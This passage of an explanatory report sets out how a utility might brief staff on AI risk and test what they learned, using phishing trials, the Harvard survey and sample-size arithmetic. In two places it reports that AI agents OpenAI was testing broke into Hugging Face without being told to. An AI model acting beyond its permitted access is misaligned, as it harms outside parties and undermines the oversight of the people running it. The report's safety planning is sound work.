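Korbak reports being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and says that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.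 The three sent their letter to OpenAI's leadership and then posted it on 8 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In it, they warn that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence needed to settle it is inside the company. A developer needs to protect secrets, and a real leak would be a fair reason for dismissal. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Senate Bill 53 may not help much, since its new protection covers reports to officials and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

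Whoever is right, anyone at OpenAI who was unsure what they could tell an evaluator now has a reason to say less. An employer can reduce that uncertainty by writing down in advance what staff may share and with whom, and by having someone outside the reporting line review any dismissal of a person who recently raised a safety concern. The utility should do both before it invites 2,000 people to speak up.

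### The utility's finished briefing

The briefing runs to about 490 words and fits on one page. Staff get only the left column.

| Sentence | Choice behind it |
|---|---|
| "This page is about the dangers of AI, from mistakes on our own network to disasters that could kill millions of people." | Names the worst outcome at once, so that nobody feels tricked later. |
| "It is not about jobs. The chief executive wrote to you about those on 7 December." | Clerks might otherwise read it as a hint of redundancies. |
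| "We chose the AI agents in our control rooms and expect them to save money, so we asked the union's safety representative to look for anything this page leaves out." | Declares the company's interest and gives readers a check on it. |
| "The agents can change pump speeds on their own, but an operator has to approve every valve change." | Replaces "a person is always in control", which was false. |
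| "In a year of use they have caused no outages, and operators rejected 3 of the last 100 valve changes they recommended." | Keeps the good news beside the fact that qualifies it. |
| "Nobody has yet estimated how likely they are to cause a regional blackout, or tested whether we could run the network by hand for several days." | States exactly what is unknown, where "some uncertainty" would cost trust and tell people nothing. |
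| "We will do both by 31 March and send you the results." | Makes a promise that staff can check. |
| "Criminals and foreign governments already use AI to attack computer systems, and a company like ours is an obvious target." | Leaves out "may", because the evidence is strong. |
| "In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to." | Names a real event. The writer cut "rogue", which shifts the blame from the company to the machine. |
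| "The break-in hurt nobody." | Without this, some readers would imagine casualties. |
| "On 2 December we tried to reach the internet from every account our agents use, and every attempt failed." | Answers one specific fear with a test that would probably have found the problem. |
| "In late 2025 a panel of AI specialists estimated the chance that AI used for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by September 2030." | Gives the cause and the end date before any number. |
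| "By catastrophe they meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similar damage to society." | Readers would otherwise supply their own definition. |
| "Their estimates averaged about 21 percent if nobody adds new safeguards, and about 12 percent if governments and companies take practical steps." | Shows both conditions, and that precautions should help. The decimals are gone. |
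| "They disagreed widely, and there are no past cases to check their figures against." | The weakest sentence here, until the analyst's range replaces "widely". |
| "These figures do not measure the chance that our own network will fail." | Corrects the misreading that would matter most at work. |
| "Specialists also disagree about whether AI could kill most people or everyone." | Staff asked about this, so leaving it out would look like evasion. |
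| "In a 2026 survey, the typical expert put the chance that AI contributes to the deaths of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI improves slowly and 10 percent if it improves quickly." | Uses a structured survey with a stated method. |
| "A senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone within ten years." | Staff have seen this in the news. The page identifies it as one insider's opinion. |
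| "You can't prevent disasters on that scale from your job, and we aren't asking you to." | Avoids inventing an action to make people feel better. |
| "Governments and AI developers can reduce the danger, and as a citizen you can tell them what you think they should do." | Mentions influence without recommending a policy or a party. |
| "At work, never give your password to an AI agent or a caller, and if an instruction looks wrong, phone the control room on the number on your badge before you follow it." | Offers two actions that work and that everybody can take. |
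| "Nobody will blame you for a false alarm, and you can report a concern to the safety representative without giving your name." | Deals with the main reason people stay silent. |
| "We will update this page by 31 March, or sooner if something on it is wrong, and mark every change." | Prepares readers for new facts, so that a correction won't look like a reversal. |

The page leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate for smaller disasters and the argument that slow-moving organizations will delay AI's effects. Both matter, and a sceptical employee could fairly complain about the second omission. The evidence sheet covers both, and the utility should put it on the intranet beside the page.

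### Delivery to each group

Everyone should receive the page on the same morning, so nobody hears about it second-hand. Discussions should follow within the week, during working hours and never just before a night shift.

| Group | Format | Who leads | What they practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rooms (150) | Half a day, in groups of ten, on a simulator | Safety officer and an experienced operator | Rejecting a wrong valve change while the phone rings; disconnecting the agents; running the network by hand |
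| IT and security (50) | Half a day, in two groups | Head of IT security, with an outside investigator | Finding a stranger in an agent's account; deciding whether to cut off the supplier; writing the first statement to staff |
| Repair crews | 30 minutes at the depot | Crew supervisor | Refusing to dig until the control room confirms an agent's work order |
| Phone staff | 30 minutes, in pairs | Team manager | Telling a customer that nobody yet knows the cause of an outage, and when the next update is due |
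| Billing, offices and meter readers | 30 minutes, in groups of about 20 | Line manager | Hanging up on a caller who sounds like the chief executive, and ringing back on a known number |

This takes about 1,700 working hours, 800 for the first two groups and 900 for the other 1,800 people. Half a day for everyone would take 8,000 hours. Burke's results suggest that hands-on practice makes the most difference where a mistake could do severe harm, so the 200 people who can stop an agent get the long sessions.

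Before the control room exercise, the safety officer should tell operators that no one's job depends on how they perform. Line managers should write down any questions they can't answer, and the safety officer should post the answers within a week for everyone to read. Contractors who work on the network should get the same page and reporting line as employees, because they may be the first to see that an AI agent has opened the wrong valve.

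## Testing whether a message informed people

After the discussions, the utility will have attendance sheets, feedback forms and comments. A manager could use them to tell the directors that 96 percent of staff attended, 88 percent found the briefing useful and 70 percent now take AI risk more seriously. All three figures could be correct even if most staff had misunderstood the page.

### Attendance, satisfaction and concern

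Attendance shows only that people were present. UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, requires employees to take a yearly computer security course. Researchers there sent staff fake phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found that people who had just finished the course clicked the links about as often as people who had last taken it over a year earlier.

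Satisfaction ratings are also a poor test of whether a message informed people. In the evaluation chapter of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2011 guide to risk communication, Julie Downs points out that people are poor judges of how much they know, because they can't see what they have missed. They also tend to give the answers they think the questioner wants, and an employee who has just heard a manager describe the dangers of AI can guess what those are.

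Staff may say a message raised their awareness when other questions detect no change, so such reports are weak evidence that they learned something. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of a tool that points out risks to people while they use a chatbot. Afterward, 44 of 45 people agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms, but their ratings of concern about particular risks had not changed significantly. They may well have noticed more risks without worrying more about them. The group was also too small to reveal a modest change in concern.

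People who write about AI catastrophe most often measure whether their message raised concern. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned. Wilson didn't ask any factual questions or include a comparison group that read nothing.

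Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in July and August. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. The second described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and people stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering. That is success for a campaign, as it was for Trippenbach and colleagues, who ranked messages by their power to mobilize people. The utility would also need to know whether listeners concluded too much from one break-in that hurt nobody.

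A message can increase fear while reducing understanding. In an experiment about unexploded ammunition left in the ground, some people saw a chart that showed those who were harmed but not those who weren't. The chart made people more afraid and less able to understand how large the risk was.

### The Harvard event survey

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, audience members answered the same anonymous survey about how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies continued largely unimpeded.

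*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that attendees' median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. About 180 people attended, and the result covers the 89 whose before and after answers the researchers could match. People chose from seven bands, and the median moved up one band, from "40 to 60 percent" to "60 to 80 percent". The figures of 50 and 70 are the midpoints of those bands, so a shift from 59 to 61 percent would have looked the same. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

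The survey can show that opinions moved, but not whether they became more accurate, because no question had a known answer. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered nearly the same question with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. By that standard, the audience's estimates started far too high and moved further away. But the researchers weren't told to assume that companies would continue unimpeded, AI has advanced a great deal since, and Soares thinks the typical researcher is wrong. If he is right, the audience moved towards the truth.

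The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Average confidence rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, since someone who was guessing before the talk had reason to feel surer after it. But a newcomer who learns that specialists disagree sharply about extinction might reasonably become less sure.

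Newcomers' estimates also changed the most. Nine of those 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Before the event, people's estimates didn't depend noticeably on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey also had no comparison group, and the two people who ran the event evaluated it themselves. A couple of extra questions would have made the survey far more useful, such as "What was the median answer when AI researchers were asked this in 2023?" and "What reason did Kestin give for thinking that today's AI might be easier to align with human values?" (The reason was that these models learn from human writing.) Listeners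 could answer both correctly whether they believed the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 90 percent.

### Seven criteria, turned into questions

Neil Weinstein and Peter Sandman worked on this problem with radon, where the aim was to explain the size of the risk. Their 1993 paper, *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, proposes seven tests. The audience should understand the message, agree with its interpretation or advice, and find it clear and helpful. People with more radon at home should be more worried, or more ready to act, than people with less. People who face a worse hazard should respond more strongly than people who face a milder one, and people at equal risk should respond alike. Any mistakes should mostly be of the less harmful kind.

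The utility has to change one of these tests. It bought the AI agents, so it has a stake in its own interpretation of the risk, and testing whether employees agree with that interpretation would measure persuasion. It should test whether they agree with the evidence instead. It should also measure employees' trust and distress, which are not on the list.

Weinstein (2003), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Risk Perceptions*, complained that health researchers had reduced a complex subject to ratings of how likely and how bad a danger is. The utility's questionnaire should therefore also cover how harm could happen and what would stop it.

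| What the utility checks | Question | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "Which can an agent do without approval: change a pump's speed, open a valve, both or neither?" | Most people choose the pump |
| Agreement with the evidence | "What chance would you give that AI used for weapons or cyberattacks causes a catastrophe by September 2030, if nobody adds safeguards?" | Most answers fall within the specialists' range |
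| Telling larger dangers from smaller | "Which is likelier: an agent's mistake cuts off water to several thousand homes for a few hours, or it helps cut off power to a million customers for three days?" | Most people choose the smaller event |
| Exposure | "How likely is it that an agent's mistake will affect your work this year?" | Operators give higher answers than billing clerks |
| Uniform understanding | No new question; compare the answers of teams that do the same work | Similar results from one depot to the next |
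| Intended action | "Someone who sounds like the chief executive phones and asks for your password. What do you do?" | "Hang up and ring back on a number I already have" |
| Fairness | "Did the page seem slanted for or against AI? What did it leave out?" | Supporters and critics of AI both call it fair |
| Trust | "Would the company tell you if an agent had caused an accident?" | Answers that match the company's record |
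| Distress | "In the past two weeks, has worry about AI affected your sleep or concentration?" | No higher among people who have read the page |

Every factual question also needs a "don't know" option. The question about the caller describes a specific situation because, as Downs explains, vague intentions predict behaviour poorly, since almost everybody intends to "be careful".

People often fail to tell larger risks from smaller ones even when they have the numbers. In 1993 researchers asked 1,402 American homeowners to imagine that their houses contained radiation. Some read that it came from natural radon and would give 40 in 1,000 people lung cancer. Others read that it came from illegally used nuclear waste and would give one person in 100,000 lung cancer. The first risk was 4,000 times greater, but the two groups felt about equally threatened. Adding a chart that compared the risk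 with more familiar ones brought people's reactions closer to the numbers. The utility's staff could also remember every figure and still fear a smaller risk more than a larger one.

### From a draft to a trial

Before anyone sends the page, the safety representative can hold think-aloud sessions, like those for the radon brochures, with perhaps 20 employees, one at a time. If a meter reader gets to "a catastrophe by September 2030" and says, "So that's when they expect it," the writer needs to change that sentence. Group discussions are a poor substitute because people influence one another's answers, and Downs notes that any statistical analysis would have to count each group as a single case.

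A pilot with 40 other employees then tests the questionnaire. A question can't show what the page taught people if nearly everyone answers it correctly without reading the page, or if nobody understands the question. The pilot should include a question about one fact that staff could learn only from the page, such as the date by which the utility has promised its blackout estimate. If few employees know the date afterwards, poor scores on other questions may mean that people didn't read the page, not that its explanations failed.

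The questionnaire shouldn't hint at the answers the utility hopes for. Zhou and colleagues told participants in their trial of chatbot warnings only that the study was about attitudes to using AI for health information. The utility can truthfully call its own questionnaire "Questions about AI at work" and have an outsider collect the answers, with a team code but no name on each form.

To measure the page's effect, the utility needs to compare similar people who have and haven't read it. Comparing employees who chose to read it with those who didn't would be misleading. Downs gives the example of diners who order from the children's menu. They probably drink fewer martinis than other diners, but the menu isn't the reason. Similarly, employees who open an email about AI are probably already interested in it.

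Random assignment solves this problem. In a staggered rollout, a random half of the teams would get the page now, the rest would get it a month later, and everyone would answer the questions in between. This doesn't suit the utility, which has promised to tell everybody on the same morning and whose staff would talk across teams anyway. It can randomize the date of the questionnaire instead. Of the 90 teams of 20 outside the control rooms and IT, a random 45 would answer in the week before the page arrives and the other 45 in the week after their discussion. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could learn from seeing the questions earlier. The design has one serious weakness, which is that a big AI story in the news between the two dates would affect only the second group.

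The utility can stagger the team discussions of the March update. Everybody would get the new page at once, but half of the teams would discuss it in April and the other half in May. A questionnaire at the end of April would measure what the discussion adds to the page. Anything staff need for their safety, such as the advice on passwords, should go to all of them immediately.

People also forget what they learn. Ho and colleagues cite studies of security training in which quiz scores fell back to their starting level within four or five months, and one in which the gains disappeared after a month. The utility should therefore ask again after one month and after five. By then all the teams will have read the page, so these later rounds measure what staff remember but can't separate the page's effect from that of anything else they have heard.

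### How many people the test needs

Suppose half of the staff can already say which actions need an operator's approval, and the utility hopes the page will raise that to 60 percent. It needs enough people to tell a real rise from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then

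n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person.

This formula assumes that employees' answers are independent, but members of a team hear the same discussion and repeat one another's mistakes. The intra-team correlation measures how much more alike teammates' answers are than those of people from different teams. If the correlation is 0.05, the utility has to multiply the sample by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, which gives about 750 people per group.

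With 45 teams in each group, the utility has 900 people per group. If only 70 percent answer, about 14 per team, the multiplier falls to 1.65 and the required sample to about 635 per group, while 630 will have answered. So 70 percent is roughly the lowest response rate that would work. But the 0.05 correlation within teams is an assumption. If it were 0.10, the utility would need more than 1,100 people per group even if all 20 members of every team answered, and it has only 900.

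The same calculation shows that the utility can't detect some harms. If the page raised the share of staff losing sleep or concentration from 4 to 6 percent, dozens of people would be harmed, but detecting the increase would take about 1,860 people per group, even before adjusting for teams. The utility should therefore print the counselling service's number on the questionnaire and have supervisors watch for distress, whatever the averages show.

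The 150 operators are too few for a trial of this kind. If half of them answered before the training and half after it, in groups of ten, the utility could reliably detect only an improvement as large as 50 to about 76 percent. But it doesn't need a trial to learn whether each operator knows how to stop an agent. The safety officer can ask all 150 during the simulator session, and the 50 IT and security staff during theirs, and explain the answer to anyone who gets it wrong. Checking each person matters because even if 95 percent of the operators knew the answer, seven or eight would not.

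### Scoring answers against the evidence

On the question about weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate from Saeri and colleagues' panel was about 21 percent without new safeguards. Suppose the utility's analyst finds in the published data that the specialists' estimates run from 2 to 50 percent, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths (this range is invented for the example). The range is wider than the middle half that the page should report, so that employees who agree with a sizeable minority of specialists don't count as mistaken.

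The table shows invented results for three groups of staff. To keep the arithmetic simple, answers below the range have an average of 1 percent, those within it 21 percent and those above it 70 percent.

| Group | Below 2% | Within 2–50% | Above 50% | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that haven't read the page | 50% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| Teams that read it and had the planned discussion | 10% | 85% | 5% | 21% |
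| Teams whose managers added their own opinions | 64% | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The average is the same in every row and almost exactly matches the panel's, but half of the employees who hadn't read the page thought the danger negligible, and a fifth thought a catastrophe more likely than not. The page corrected most of both errors. In the third row, where managers improvised, some played the danger down and others played it up, and their errors cancelled out in the average. Someone who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that staff already understood the danger, that the page did nothing and that the improvising did no harm.

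Downs warns about people who change a message as they deliver it. Well-meaning teachers, for example, often adapt material for their classes and usually weaken it. The utility could check for this by sitting in on a few discussions.

The utility should not aim for 100 percent within the range either. One specialist in ten answered below the range and one in ten above it, so a workforce whose beliefs matched the panel's would have 10 percent below, 80 percent within and 10 percent above. Employees can also understand the evidence and reject it, so the questionnaire should ask separately, "What did the panel estimate, on average?" Someone who answers "about 21 percent" but gives a personal estimate of 1 percent has understood the page and disagrees with it, while someone who thinks the panel's average was 1 percent has misread it.

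The last of Weinstein and Sandman's criteria is about which mistakes matter more. An operator who overestimates how often the agents are wrong will make some unnecessary phone calls, but one who underestimates it may approve the wrong valve, so the utility should prefer overestimates. The choice is harder for beliefs about human extinction, because nobody at the utility can act on them at work. Someone who overestimates the danger could lose months of sleep, and someone who underestimates it could be a less informed voter.

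### The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues' study is a good model for testing a workforce because it measured what employees did. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and, from January to October 2023, sent each employee about one fake phishing email a month. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link saw a training page. The page was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an exercise with questions. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message.

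Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31 percent for one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in August, with no comparison group, would see its failure rate fall by more than 90 percent and could credit its training for the drop.

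This may explain some of the more optimistic results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 percent fall in susceptibility within six to eight months, although the researchers acknowledge that their methods did not fully rule out other explanations.

The training in San Diego had a small effect partly because few people read it. Over half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and staff finished the material only 24 percent of the time. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The utility's half-hour discussions should hold people's attention longer than a web page that appears after a mistake, but the trial doesn't show whether the extra attention would change their behaviour.

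The hospital system told staff that their results would not affect their jobs, and the university researchers saw only anonymous records. Employees knew that such exercises happened but not when. The utility should make the same promises before it tests anyone.

Employers that already run phishing exercises could misjudge their training if they study old records instead of comparing random groups. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 exercises at a university with 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one fake email, and so saw a training page, clicked on the next one 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't clicked. Only people who had clicked saw the page, and most of the gap came from lasting differences between employees. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and the page together raised the chance of clicking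 on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails did better.

### Testing beliefs about an event nobody can observe

Johnson and Fisher could check whether homeowners' perceptions of radon risk matched objective measures of it. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so a questionnaire can't show whether an employee who puts it at 20 percent is more accurate than one who puts it at 5 percent. The utility can still test several things that should accompany an accurate belief.

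A test can check whether employees know what specialists estimate, that specialists disagree, and which conditions the estimates assume. It can also include a question about what would change employees' minds, such as another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If an employee answers that nothing would, the message has probably not taught them to treat the estimates as uncertain.

The utility can also test calibration on facts it can look up. Staff could mark 20 statements about the agents as true or false and say how sure they are of each. About nine in ten of the answers given with 90 percent confidence should be correct. If only six in ten are, people are overconfident about their own workplace, and there is little reason to expect better judgement on harder subjects. The same method works for forecasts with a short deadline. In January, staff could estimate the chance that an AI company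 will report another break-in by one of its agents before July, and the utility could later compare their estimates with the outcome. It would need a dozen or more such forecasts, because a single one shows almost nothing. An event with a 20 percent chance still happens one time in five.

Drills come closest to testing what people would do. The security team can phone randomly chosen staff using an imitation of the chief executive's voice and count how many hang up and ring back. An agent can send repair crews a false work order, as long as a supervisor is there to stop them before they dig. Drills are still proxies, and as Downs puts it, the further a measure is from the real goal, the less a good result proves. If staff hang up on a fake caller, that is good evidence that they would protect their passwords but very weak evidence of how they would cope with a regional blackout lasting days.

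No trial appears to have tested messages about catastrophic AI risk on employees. The nearest is *Making Workers AI Ready*, due to run until May 2027, which gives workers information and clear policies on AI to see whether they then use it more. Its premise is that many workers feel more threatened by AI than the evidence justifies. Related experiments have tested other groups. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants articles about severe, large-scale dangers, mainly to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

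If the utility runs its test, it should publish the questions and the results, including disappointing ones. One employer's data won't settle much, because the effect may be small. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent correct, half the increase the utility hopes for, would take about 1,560 independent people per group, or about 3,000 in teams of 20. That is three times as many as the utility has, so several employers would have to ask their staff the same questions.
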